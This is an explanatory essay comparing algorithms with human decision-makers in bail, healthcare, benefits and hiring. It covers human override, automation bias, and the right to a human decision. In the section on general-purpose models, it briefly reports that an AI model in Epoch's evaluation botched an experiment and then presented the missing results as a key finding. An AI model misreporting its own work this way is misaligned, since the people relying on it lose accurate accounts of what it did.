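The researchers counted cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved well on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a mistake if the defendant then misbehaved. They could observe the second kind of mistake but not the first. Randomisation solves this for the comparison between judges with and without the tool. The share of unnecessary bail decisions equals

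(share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond) − (share who got a signature bond and behaved well)

The first term is unknown, but it is the same in both groups apart from chance, so subtracting one group's error rate from the other's removes it. The difference was close to zero, so judges who saw the recommendation were no more accurate than judges who did not. They agreed with it about 75% of the time, compared with 70% for the other judges, and demanded cash bail in 26% of cases, compared with 25%.

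The tool alone is harder to assess because it never made the decisions in the trial. The table still allows a rough calculation for new violent crime, which was recorded in about 5% of all cases. If that rate held among the 195 defendants to whom the judge gave a signature bond against the tool's advice, the tool was right about 10 of them and wrong about 185, so the judge was right in 175 more cases. The outcomes of the other 89 disagreements are missing, but even if the tool was right in all of them, the judge would still have been right in 86 more cases overall. Even then, more than 27% of the 195 would have to have committed a violent crime for the tool to match the judge.

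Ben-Michael and colleagues reach the same conclusion with more careful methods, and also examine how it depends on how bad each mistake is. For violent crime, their test favours the judge if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed crime. For missed court dates, the ratio must be at least 1.63, so there is no clear winner if the two errors are equally bad. A large language model that they tried in place of the judge also did worse, although it dated from 2024. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method.

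### How both results can hold

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on courts and separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than people, and whether people decide better when they have it. A tool that does well on one may not do well on the next. The New York study addresses the second question, and the randomised half of the Dane County trial addresses the third. Dyevre finds that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, as one would expect if judges mostly decide as they did before.

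The two studies tested different algorithms, which may be why they still seem to disagree about whether the algorithm outperforms the judge when each works alone. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a flexible model to hundreds of thousands of local cases, whereas the Public Safety Assessment adds up a short list of factors and uses thresholds set by a local formula.

The New York and Dane County studies also held different things fixed. The main New York estimate keeps the number of people in jail constant and changes only who is jailed, so the algorithm gains nothing by being more lenient or more severe. In Dane County, following the tool would have meant requiring bail in 36% of the cases in the table, while the judge required it in 25%. Only about 5% of defendants go on to commit a violent crime, so severity alone produces many errors. A rule of never requiring bail would be wrong in about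 5% of cases, less often than either the judge or the tool. Much of the judge's lead on this measure may therefore come from requiring bail less often rather than from picking the right people. Repeating the New York test would mean raising the tool's threshold until it also required bail in 25% of cases, then comparing the defendants each selected.

A county about to adopt the tool with its existing thresholds would still want the Dane County result, because it would be getting the system evaluated there. The New York result is more useful for deciding whether a better system is possible.

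### Accurate about the wrong thing

Both bail studies assume that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, examined a commercial model for which this assumption was false. American hospitals used the model to choose the patients with the greatest health needs for a programme of extra care, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

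The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

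The data could support a better choice of what to predict. When the researchers trained one model to predict cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the first and 26.7% under the second. If the hospital had compared the cost model with a doctor who picked the sickest patients, and had scored both on the next year's bills, the model would probably have won because the doctor was correctly selecting for illness rather than cost.

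A model's inputs can also include information that reveals the outcome it is supposed to predict. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) discusses a tool from the medical-records company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy came from cases where doctors had spotted the infection first.

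### Recent trials in medicine

Medicine now has large field trials that use outcomes from patients instead of old records. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women at breast screening to a standard or an AI-supported procedure. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported procedure, an AI system scored the images first, and most low-risk images went to a single radiologist. The AI-supported procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, with 44% less reading work.

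Finding more cancers doesn't prove that a screening method is better, since some would never have caused harm and others might still be missed. So the researchers also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next, which include those the first screening missed. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that the new procedure was no worse by the trial's standard, but not that it missed fewer cancers. Waiting for missed cases to surface is slow, but it reveals errors that the original decision would otherwise hide.

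*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Physicians who later graded a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported having recovered. The study may have been too small to detect an effect on patients' health, or some of the errors may not have mattered much.

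Both trials compare clinicians who have AI with clinicians who do not. Neither can tell a hospital whether the AI would do better alone.

### General-purpose models

Comparing general-purpose models with people raises a further problem, because much of the work people want to give these models has no recorded outcome. Epoch AI, a research group, deals with this by giving models tasks from its staff's work and grading the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. They still count this as a failure, since a manager would reject or revise the same work from a person. One model, running a pilot experiment, set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the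 systems it was testing.

A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the employee standard on any task, although two of Anthropic's models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so an office that chose between them by benchmark score would have missed this difference.

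Benchmarks tend to consist of questions whose answers a computer can check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. In their test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Assessing a benefit claim involves both kinds of task. It is easy to check whether a model has added up the wages correctly, but harder to check whether it was right to believe a claimant's explanation for a missing payslip. A model's record of adding up wages correctly is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges explanations.

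AI is also improving quickly at open-ended work. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects at the benchmark's release and 15.8% by July 2026. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen reported in *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) that the figure reached 41.3% in November. The projects exclude conversations with the client, which would be a large omission in a benefit office. Still, a comparison that an office commissioned in summer could be badly out of date by winter.

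### What a fair comparison has to state

The benefit office's figures of 80 and 60 cover only flagged claims, so they would need explanation before anyone relied on them. The caseworker and the model assessed the same claims, but the model had selected them. The 900 claims it did not flag include 40 ineligible ones, and a caseworker might find some of those. To learn how many, the office would have to give caseworkers a random sample of unflagged claims and then investigate every claim in the sample. A sample of 90 a week would contain about four ineligible claims, so a useful answer would take months.

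Both sides also need the same information, or the comparison must state clearly what each had and when. The caseworker got 60 right from the file alone, but in her normal work she can telephone the claimant, which might change her score considerably. The model must not use anything that staff enter after an investigation has begun, or it will repeat the mistake of the sepsis tool.

The comparison also depends on how much harm each type of error does. The caseworker did less harm than the flag when a wrongly stopped payment counted as three times as bad as a wrongly paid claim. If her mistakes are independent of the model's, the two do equal harm at a ratio of about 2.7, and the flag does less harm at lower ratios. A supplier that reports only the share of right answers treats both errors as equally bad, even if unintentionally.

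Finally, the office has to say what it counted as a correct answer. The investigators' finding is only a proxy for eligibility, and if they knew which claims the model had flagged, they may have deferred to the model in some of the 80 cases.

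## What happens when a human can override the algorithm

In most high-stakes settings, a person still makes the final decision and can override the algorithm's recommendation. The benefit office's caseworkers, for instance, can keep paying a flagged claim. The minister knows that the model is right on 80 flags in 100 and a caseworker on 60, but those figures don't show whether the power to override helps, because that depends on which flags the caseworkers override.

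### When an override helps

If an algorithm gets 850 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right and a person reverses 200 of its answers, each reversal either corrects a mistake or makes one. The person therefore raises accuracy only if more than half of the reversals are correct.

| Reversed answers that the algorithm had right | Reversed answers that the person has right | Total right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
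| 80 | 120 | 850 − 80 + 120 = 890 (89%) |
| 100 | 100 | 850 − 100 + 100 = 850 (85%) |
| 120 | 80 | 850 − 120 + 80 = 810 (81%) |
| 170 (if she picks cases at random) | 30 | 850 − 170 + 30 = 710 (71%) |

Someone whose overrides lower accuracy from 85% to 81% may still be good at spotting mistakes. In 1,000 cases, she reverses 200 decisions and catches 80 of the algorithm's 150 errors. The algorithm is therefore wrong in 40% of the cases she reverses, compared with 15% of all cases. She could cite each of those 80 corrections as proof that the algorithm needs a human check, but she also changes 120 right answers to wrong ones.

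As an algorithm becomes more accurate, it is harder for a person to override it without lowering overall accuracy. If the algorithm decided 950 of 1,000 cases correctly, a person who reversed more than 100 decisions would lower accuracy even if she corrected all 50 mistakes.

The break-even point moves when one error is worse than the other. Suppose again that wrongly stopping a payment is three times as bad as wrongly letting one through, and that all 200 reversals restore a payment. If the algorithm was right in 120 of them, the reversals cause 120 units of harm by paying ineligible claims and prevent 240 units by restoring payments to 80 eligible claimants. The office does less harm than before, even though accuracy falls to 81%.

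### Bail judges who had the last word

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 bail cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city's algorithm added up points for factors such as age and earlier arrests, and recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. The 62 judges saw its scores and recommendation, and could override the recommendation for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

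Some of those overrides show only that a judge was more lenient or more severe than whoever set the algorithm's threshold, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the city had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who accepted the algorithm's ranking and disagreed only about the threshold would match it exactly.

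As in New York, outcomes were missing for detained defendants, so the researchers again relied on the near-random assignment of cases, here among judges who worked comparable shifts. For everyone below a given score, they plotted the share each judge released against the share of those released who then misbehaved. They drew a line through the points and extended it to estimate the misbehavior rate for an imaginary judge who released everybody. The extended line could be inaccurate, but some judges did release nearly everyone with a low score, and other ways of drawing the line gave similar results.

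By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery would have, although that figure has a wide margin of error. Releasing every defendant would have led to misconduct in an estimated 14.7% of cases, compared with 15.9% among the defendants the judges released. Those rates are close enough that they could be equal, but even then the judges' choices would not have lowered the misconduct rate. The version that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main findings: 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, 10% did better, and most overrides were no better than random.

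The judges might have had a goal that these outcomes don't measure. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge could reasonably worry more about violence than about missed hearings. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges did differently

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm are hard to pick out by their careers or habits. They had no more years of experience than their colleagues, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants with similar scores and records. The only characteristic that predicted performance was a past in law enforcement, and judges who had one were less likely to beat the algorithm.

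The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more lenient than the better judges when court staff had noted a warning sign about a defendant, such as a threat to other people, although those warnings did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, without figures on what the defendant could pay. Better judges more often ordered drug treatment or supervision.

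Other cases also influenced the weaker judges. After they heard the case of a defendant who had been out on bail and now faced a charge of serious violence, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rank the judges reliably. But skill persisted. A judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well, and better than years of experience did.

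The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which rarely lasted five minutes. A caseworker who can telephone a claimant may learn much more than the judges did. But the better and worse judges had the same reports, and extra information made some judges less accurate. The employer's letter helps only if the caseworker can tell that it matters more than, say, the claimant's tone on the phone.

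### Recommendations and blame

People sometimes follow a recommendation that tells them nothing new. Kentucky's 2011 law added advice against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants without changing the points table used to score risk. Albright measured the advice's effect using about 131,000 cases. Nine in ten defendants were in those two categories, yet before the law judges let fewer than a third of them avoid money bail. That share rose by 15 percentage points after the law, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

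The law also required judges to consider the risk category, which some had been ignoring, so part of the rise might have come from the prediction rather than the advice. To separate the two, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the category changes but the advice does not. The pattern there implied that judges had already used the categories in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright estimated that the advice alone made judges 30 to 40% more likely to waive money bail for defendants just below the high-risk line.

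Albright argues that the advice changed decisions, even though judges already knew the category, because it reduced the blame they could face for releasing someone. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can expect criticism, whereas nobody can show that a detained defendant would have behaved well. If the legislature has recommended release, the judge can point to that recommendation.

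Albright inferred the role of blame from judges' behaviour, which changed as a model of blame predicts, whereas a model in which advice only conveys information predicts no change. Anecdotes also support this explanation, such as New York judges saying in court that the law had forced them to release people. But other explanations would also fit the Kentucky figures. Judges may have felt obliged to do what the legislature asked, or they may have disliked having to give a reason for each override, although a couple of words on the telephone were enough.

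Evidence from elections suggests that judges follow algorithms more from fear of blame than from respect for their accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Respect for the algorithm's accuracy would not explain a temporary change timed to elections.

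The benefit office could create the same pressure without meaning to. If managers reprimand a caseworker who clears a claim that turns out to be ineligible, but never one who wrongly stops a payment on the model's advice, the office should expect few overrides. The low override rate would then not show that the model is usually right.

### Combining people and AI in experiments

Courts are unusual workplaces, so findings from them may not hold elsewhere. A 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 370 effect sizes from 74 studies, with tasks ranging from classifying images to predicting house prices. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed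 people. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output did not reliably help.

That is a demanding comparison. A caseworker might get 75% of claims right alone and 81% right with a model that is 85% accurate. Her decisions have improved, but the office would get more claims right by using the model alone.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examine the same 74 studies and argue that most gave people no chance to learn. In a typical experiment, a participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 studies included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case.

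The results below give the difference in performance between the human and algorithm together and the better of the two alone, in units of roughly one standard deviation. A positive number means the combination performed better.

| Conditions | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| AI also explained its output | −0.31 | +0.30 |

An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Feedback may let people learn when to believe the explanations, which would account for the large gap in the bottom row. But only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, and the two positive averages are uncertain enough that the true figures could be zero. The evidence is also correlational. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies that offered it may have differed in some other way that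 affected the results. Berger and colleagues controlled for the other study characteristics that Vaccaro's team had recorded and found that the direction of the results stayed the same, but they say that only new experiments can establish the cause.

They conclude that the research so far underestimates what people and AI could do together. But that research may still describe many offices accurately, because bail judges and caseworkers often never find out about their mistakes, which makes their jobs much more like the experiments without feedback.

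### Overriding a biased adviser

Policymakers often want a human check because it might stop an algorithm from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports how the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested this with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The professionals chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done a set of sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

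Some professionals decided alone, and 951 had advice from an AI system. One version of the system used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The other used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told participants which version they had and warned those with the first version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two versions equally often, but did not follow either very often. Even when the system clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the system. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion.

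The advice still influenced them. Professionals who worked alone leaned towards women and Germans. With the version that ignored gender and nationality, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the discriminatory version, they leaned against women and Italians. The professionals overrode the system often, but they did not aim their overrides at the biased advice, so the system's bias still affected their decisions. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for more guidance on when to override and regretted never learning whether their choices had been good.

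### Automation bias

Automation bias is the opposite failing. In its weak form, a person stops looking for evidence against the machine's output, as when a caseworker stops a payment without opening the file. In its strong form, the person has the evidence and follows the output anyway, as when a caseworker has read the employer's letter and still stops the payment.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two kinds of error that people make when overseeing an algorithm. They make omission errors when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, as when nobody looks at the 40 ineligible claims that the model missed. They make commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence. Green cites a study in which police officers in London accepted live facial recognition matches three times as often as the matches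 were correct.

Following an algorithm despite some contrary evidence is not always a bias. If wrongly following a flag is as bad as wrongly dismissing one, the caseworker is right to follow a flag that only her own impression contradicts, but not once she has the employer's letter. Not checking for contrary evidence can also be sensible if a check takes an hour and almost never changes the answer, but the office has to check some cases to know that.

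The London officers followed their system too readily, while the bail judges were too quick to depart from theirs. A general instruction to trust algorithms less might have helped the officers but made the judges' decisions worse. Both groups were bad at telling their algorithm's mistakes from its correct answers, and no instruction about how much to trust it overall would fix that.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

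Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others require that officials keep their discretion, and a few require human involvement to be "meaningful", usually without defining the word. Green's first criticism is that most of the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require.

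Green also complains that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, was imperfect, but it let judges consult the tool in sentencing because they could decide how much weight to give it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and has defended it by pointing to its workers' willingness to use their own discretion. Officials in both places treated the human check as an answer to doubts about the algorithm, but if the check doesn't work, those doubts remain and fewer people are asking about them.

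The human also becomes a convenient person to blame. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car absorbs damage to protect the people inside, whereas the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology's reputation. In Kentucky, the recommendation seems instead to have protected the judges. Both can happen in one office when a claimant complains, because the caseworker can blame the flag and the minister can blame the caseworker, who was free to override it.

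Green proposes two-stage "institutional oversight" of government algorithms, rather than banning them or letting them decide alone. First, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that its planned human oversight works. It could not use an algorithm that violates basic rights or is poorly suited to the decision, even if people check the output. Second, the agency would publish its justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

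In practice, an office can hardly show that its caseworkers are good at overriding a model before they have used it. But it could run a trial in which caseworkers mark the flags they would override, investigators establish the truth about every flagged claim, and no claimant's payment depends on the result. The trial would cost money and delay the model's introduction, but Green would probably think it worthwhile to find out whether the safeguard works.

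Green's first complaint is also too sweeping in one respect, because some people can oversee an algorithm well. A tenth of the bail judges improved on their algorithm, and Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County which found that staff overrode many of the model's errors. Better working conditions might allow more people to do the same.

### Designing better oversight

The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, takes that view in the TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It accepts much of Green's diagnosis. It considers several assumptions flawed, including that people and machines work better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that the human operator has real authority to decide. It also calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, so signing a form would not be enough. Its remedies include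 enough time for each review, training and support, the authority and means to override, and feedback from the people affected.

The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Authority to override the algorithm is clearly necessary, since nobody can correct an output they are not allowed to change. But the bail judges had complete authority, and most of them used it badly.

The time available for each case probably matters too. Someone with forty files to review in a four-hour afternoon has six minutes for each, too little to telephone an employer. Neither the bail study nor the Joint Research Centre experiment varied how long people had, so they cannot show how much difference an extra ten minutes would make. With more time, a weak decision-maker would also find more irrelevant details to react to.

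Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on the few relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out and to ignore the rest, but they did not test the idea. Such training would require knowing which facts are relevant, and the office's count of employers' letters is an example of how to find out.

Feedback has the most direct support, though the evidence, from Berger and colleagues, is tentative. It also takes a lot of work to provide. When a caseworker overrides a flag and keeps paying, the office can investigate the claim later and tell her whether she was right. But if she follows the flag and the claimant doesn't pursue the claim, giving her feedback means investigating a case that everyone regards as closed.

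An office that collected this information could also use it to decide who should be able to override what. In the bail study, the weaker group of judges raised misconduct by an average of 3.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, and the better group lowered it by 1.5. Letting only the better group override would work better than letting every judge override or none, if the office could tell which judges were in that group. A caseworker who makes five overrides a week needs about 20 weeks to reach 100, which is barely enough to distinguish someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is right half the time. The office would learn faster by tracking overrides by reason, such as a letter about a late wage, because it could then pool those of all its caseworkers.

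## The right to a human decision

Suppose the benefit office tracks its caseworkers' overrides for a year and finds that none improved on the model's decision. If only accuracy mattered, the model could now decide alone. But some lawyers and philosophers think a claimant could still object to this, even if the model was right about her claim, because she deserves more than a correct result. European law has given people a limited right of this kind since 2018, and in August 2026 a regulator fined Uber almost €825 million for violating it.

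### Judging the individual case

A model treats the cleaner as a member of a class when it flags her because claimants with her pattern of wages are usually ineligible. German lawyers call the alternative *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) links the idea to Aristotle's remark that some things, including human behaviour, cannot be spoken of rightly in general terms. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can serve this kind of justice, which means assessing each case on its merits without generalising from earlier ones.

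But people generalise too. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer for the view that decisions which seem to consider the individual are really generalisations. When the caseworker believes the employer's letter, she relies on what such letters usually mean, and of the twelve flagged claimants who had one, two were ineligible. The letter is better evidence than the flag, but she is still generalising. The complaint may therefore just be a demand for more precise evidence, which a model could also use.

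Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, explains the remaining difference between the letter and the flag with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue, while the owner, who is out, guesses that it is. Both have good grounds for the belief, but if the screen had been red, the friend would have noticed and the owner would still have guessed blue. The letter is like the friend's glance, since the employer would probably not have written it if the wage had been on time. The flag is more like the guess, because two wages in one month can trigger it whether or not the claimant is eligible.

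Huq accepts that this matters when the state holds people responsible for what they did, since a penalty that people face however they act deters nobody. But Huq argues that deterrence is the state's interest, so it gives the individual no ground for complaint. Most public uses of machine learning are predictions, and Huq also sees no objection to basing predictions on population-wide evidence. Governments already use such evidence to justify requiring seat belts.

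This reply does not fit the benefit office case well. Whether the cleaner earned too much last month is a fact about the past. She also has her own interest in a test that responds to what she does, since otherwise accurate reporting could not protect her from being flagged.

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, concede that people rely on averages as much as models do, but they worry that a popular model repeats its mistakes everywhere. Suppose each of ten employers has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will reject about six good applicants in a million. If they all use the same model, they will all reject 300,000 in a million. Real employers share some prejudices, so the true gap is smaller, but an applicant misjudged by one employer usually has a better chance elsewhere than one misjudged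 by a shared model.

Cen and Raghavan propose that a decision-maker should consider whether the person is an exception to the rule, taking more care when the possible harm is greater. When the harm is serious, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception and act only once confident that the person is not. Cen and Raghavan compare this with *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because courts had to consider the individual offender's character and record.

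This right does not strictly require a human. A system could prompt the cleaner for her payslips before flagging her, and a language model could read her explanation. A person can still ask a question that the system's designers didn't anticipate, though that advantage shrinks as models get better at generating questions.

### The right to explanation

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model to identify poorly performing teachers and used its results in deciding whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people an explanation in such cases. On her account, a right must protect an important and widespread interest, and do so better than the alternatives would and without imposing too great a burden. Here that interest is "informed self-advocacy", people's ability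 to look after their interests within an institution they cannot avoid. It includes three abilities that require different information.

| Ability | What the person needs to know | In the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Representation: having a say in the rules | The rule and the main reasons for it | Why two wages in one month count against a claimant |
| Accountability: getting mistakes corrected | The rule and why it justified the decision | Why the claimant's income seemed to exceed the limit |
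| Agency: planning so as to meet the rules | What people can do to get a better result | That claimants should report a late wage in advance |

Vredenburgh does not ask for a full account of what happened inside the model. An Australian government system looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Seasonal workers received mistaken debt notices because the system overestimated their income in periods when they earned little or nothing. Once campaigns publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing how the system had processed their own case.

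A score alone is often not enough to show people that they may have grounds for complaint. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants do not have a lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh thinks few would know from the score that they had anything to complain about.

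However, an explanation short enough to follow may omit the detail that mattered, and a full one may be useless to anyone without an expert's help. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain their rules in general terms and provide free experts and advocates to help people use them. For high-stakes decisions that impose a harm or deny someone an entitlement, she would also forbid opaque methods that leave people no way to learn how to meet the rules.

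That could mean giving up a more accurate model. If the office replaced its model with an explainable one that was right on 75 flags in 100 instead of 80, it would wrongly stop five more payments for every 100 flags. But some of the 25 wrongly flagged claimants could use the explanation to get their money back, so the explainable model might still leave fewer people without their rent.

Huq replies that governments often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court declines to hear cases without explanation, for example, and trial judges reject objections to evidence in the same way. The reasons people do give can also be wrong. The bail judges who became harsher after an unrelated violent case are unlikely to have cited that case when they detained the next defendant.

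Huq adds that a machine's decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they chose its data and its aim. That is a good reply about the target and the threshold, since somebody chose both. It is weaker when a learned model counts late wages against a claimant. If nobody decided that they should count, the office can offer only a correlation as a reason.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases no such right exists, because an explanation would be superfluous, impossible to obtain, or a poor way of getting people what they want. A claimant whose payment has stopped, for example, mainly wants the money. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think these cases are too rare to support a right. How common they are depends on the institution, though. The cleaner hardly needs an explanation if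 the office checks payslips itself, but she badly needs one if it waits for claimants to object.

Even if Vredenburgh is right, a machine could provide the explanation. She suggests that AI systems might act as the free experts when less is at stake.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a machine's decision can fail to respect a person even if human experts agree that it is correct. Someone who receives a life sentence, or learns that an insurer will not pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for their life. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight". People who hand such decisions to machines also lose some of their own capacity for judgement. The argument covers high-stakes decisions where a relationship already creates duties, such as a doctor's duties to a patient,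 and Susienka wants public debate to settle which decisions qualify.

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) discusses two related arguments. The first is that the law needs a human to hold responsible, because software cannot compensate a victim or be deterred by a penalty. The second is that people can respond with empathy. For example, a teacher who talks to a failing student may find out that the student is caring for siblings, and can then extend a deadline.

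Accountability does not require a person to decide every case. The minister can answer to parliament for decisions that no caseworker made, and the office can pay compensation for them. Much of what the teacher achieves comes from learning a relevant fact, which a well-designed system might collect with a question. But neither arrangement meets Susienka's demand, since a minister cannot think seriously about 1,000 new claimants a week.

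Huq doubts that a human decision is always more respectful than an algorithmic one. A person who goes before an official may have to expose their failings to a powerful stranger, who may rank them in minutes or dislike them. Benefit claimants already face stigma, so an impersonal system might spare them some humiliation. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between someone reporting a change of address and someone about to lose their home.

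Susienka's argument also gives little support to human decisions as many offices make them. A caseworker who clears forty files in an afternoon is not bearing the moral weight of any of them. The argument supports a right to have somebody consider the case seriously, which takes much more effort than signing a decision.

A right to a human decision may also reduce accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, human overrides lowered the number of right answers from 850 to 810. If the decisions concern small top-up payments, it would be hard to tell the forty additional people who received wrong decisions that respect for claimants required those mistakes. The case for accepting some loss of accuracy is stronger when the decision is a life sentence, although the mistakes are then worse too.

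### Huq's alternative

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, failed an automated background check and could not get federal housing assistance. One conscientious person investigated and found that the system had flagged her by mistake. Her case seems to show why everyone needs access to a human.

Huq draws a different conclusion, because reviewers who correct some mistakes will make others. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion to depart from what Huq calls a very elementary algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and almost doubled in some jurisdictions. That is evidence of inconsistency, though some judges may have been correcting for guidelines that were too harsh.

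Huq also objects that if only people with bad results can ask for review, the reviewers' errors will be unevenly distributed. In the benefit office, every such error would be a payment to someone ineligible. An office that considers wrongly stopping a payment three times as bad as wrongly paying a claim might welcome that imbalance.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. Besides being calibrated in the statistical sense, the system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet common industry performance standards, and should comply with norms of due process, privacy and equality. Huq would exclude decisions that have too little data, lack a measurable outcome to predict, or require an ethical judgement.

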